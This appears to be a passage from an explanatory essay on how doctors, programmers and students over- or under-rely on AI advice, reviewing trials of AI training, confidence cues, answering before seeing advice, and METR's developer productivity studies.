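Doctors trained to use LLMs can benefit a great deal from one whose answers nobody has tampered with. In another trial in Pakistan, 58 trained doctors scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*). An earlier trial found almost no benefit for 50 doctors who had not had this training (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without.

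The course may not explain the difference, because the doctors in Pakistan had much more room to improve. Without an LLM, they scored over 30 points lower than the doctors in the study by Goh and colleagues. Only a trial that gives the same LLM to trained and untrained doctors could measure what the course adds. The LLM alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it, so they were probably rejecting or overlooking some good advice. Doctors with this kind of training can therefore rely on an LLM too much in some cases and too little in others.

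### Changing the tool

Another approach is to help people as they make a decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three other LLMs.

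Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. All of them had already taken AI training, so the cues gave them something the training had not. Even a doctor who has learned in a course that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong can use a red light to decide which recommendation to check first.

The cues might help less in a real clinic. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors themselves, and the other LLMs had no reason to make the same ones. When an LLM makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may share it and mark the bad advice with a green light. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the lights and how much from the benchmark figure.

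A simpler measure is to make users answer before they see the AI's advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this and delaying the advice among the methods that researchers have tried. Both give people time to think before the AI's answer influences them.

But someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. In the trial of the symptom checker Ada, participants judged each case before they got advice, and they usually kept a wrong first answer even when Ada gave the right one. No group got the advice straight away, so the trial can't show whether answering first made participants keep their wrong answers. Koyuturk's participants also answered first, and their errors then appeared in GPT-4o's advice. Answering first is probably safer if users don't share their answer with the AI.

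Developers can also change what the AI shows with its answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised people's trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues plausibly suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can also reduce overreliance, depending on the wording.

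Redesigning a tool has a practical advantage over training its users, because it also reaches people who would never take a course or who forget what they learned. But none of these experiments compared a course with a redesigned tool on the same tasks, so we can't tell from them which helps more.

### Whether experience can replace a course

People might learn a tool's limits just by using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the evaluator METR, tested this with 16 programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

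On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The participants were experts in both programming and the projects they worked on, and they had plenty of practice with AI by the end. But a programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

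METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), used newer tools and got a different result. Programmers who returned from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, though neither estimate was statistically significant. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those tasks. People who had learned from the first study that AI slows experts down would soon have had to revise that belief.

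Expertise gives better protection when an expert can check the AI's answer against something else. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Years of reading mammograms helped the most experienced radiologists notice some of the errors, but the ten correct suggestions at the start had given everyone a reason to trust the system.

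Familiarity with AI can make people overconfident. In a study covered by Neuroscience News in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated by more. The Delaware lawyer who led AI training at his firm and then filed unchecked citations may have been overconfident in the same way.

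### The cost of too much distrust

People also underestimate AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it, and they did so slightly. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard maths problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

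Predicting AI progress is a different skill from judging a single answer, but Todd's findings still matter for teaching, because a list of things AI can't do may be out of date before the course ends. A doctor or programmer who learned such a list in 2024 might now be rejecting a lot of good advice from AI.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed quiz attempts in which students could consult ChatGPT. Students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 46 of about 315 attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 14.

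Distrust also causes more errors as a tool improves. In the Estonian experiment, ChatGPT was wrong on half the puzzles, so pupils had as many chances to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. If it had been right on 90 puzzles out of 100, and pupils had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those who read the longer text would have accepted about five wrong answers and rejected 33 right ones, for a total of 38 errors. Those who read only the introduction would have made about 23. Even if the longer text had stopped pupils from accepting any wrong answers, they would still have made 33 errors by rejecting right ones.

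These totals are only illustrative, because pupils would probably trust a better tool more. But they show why a course made up mainly of AI mistakes could leave people worse at judging when to trust AI. A better course would let people practise on both right and wrong answers and tell them after each decision whether they were right. Teachers would also have to replace the examples whenever a new model stopped making the old mistakes.
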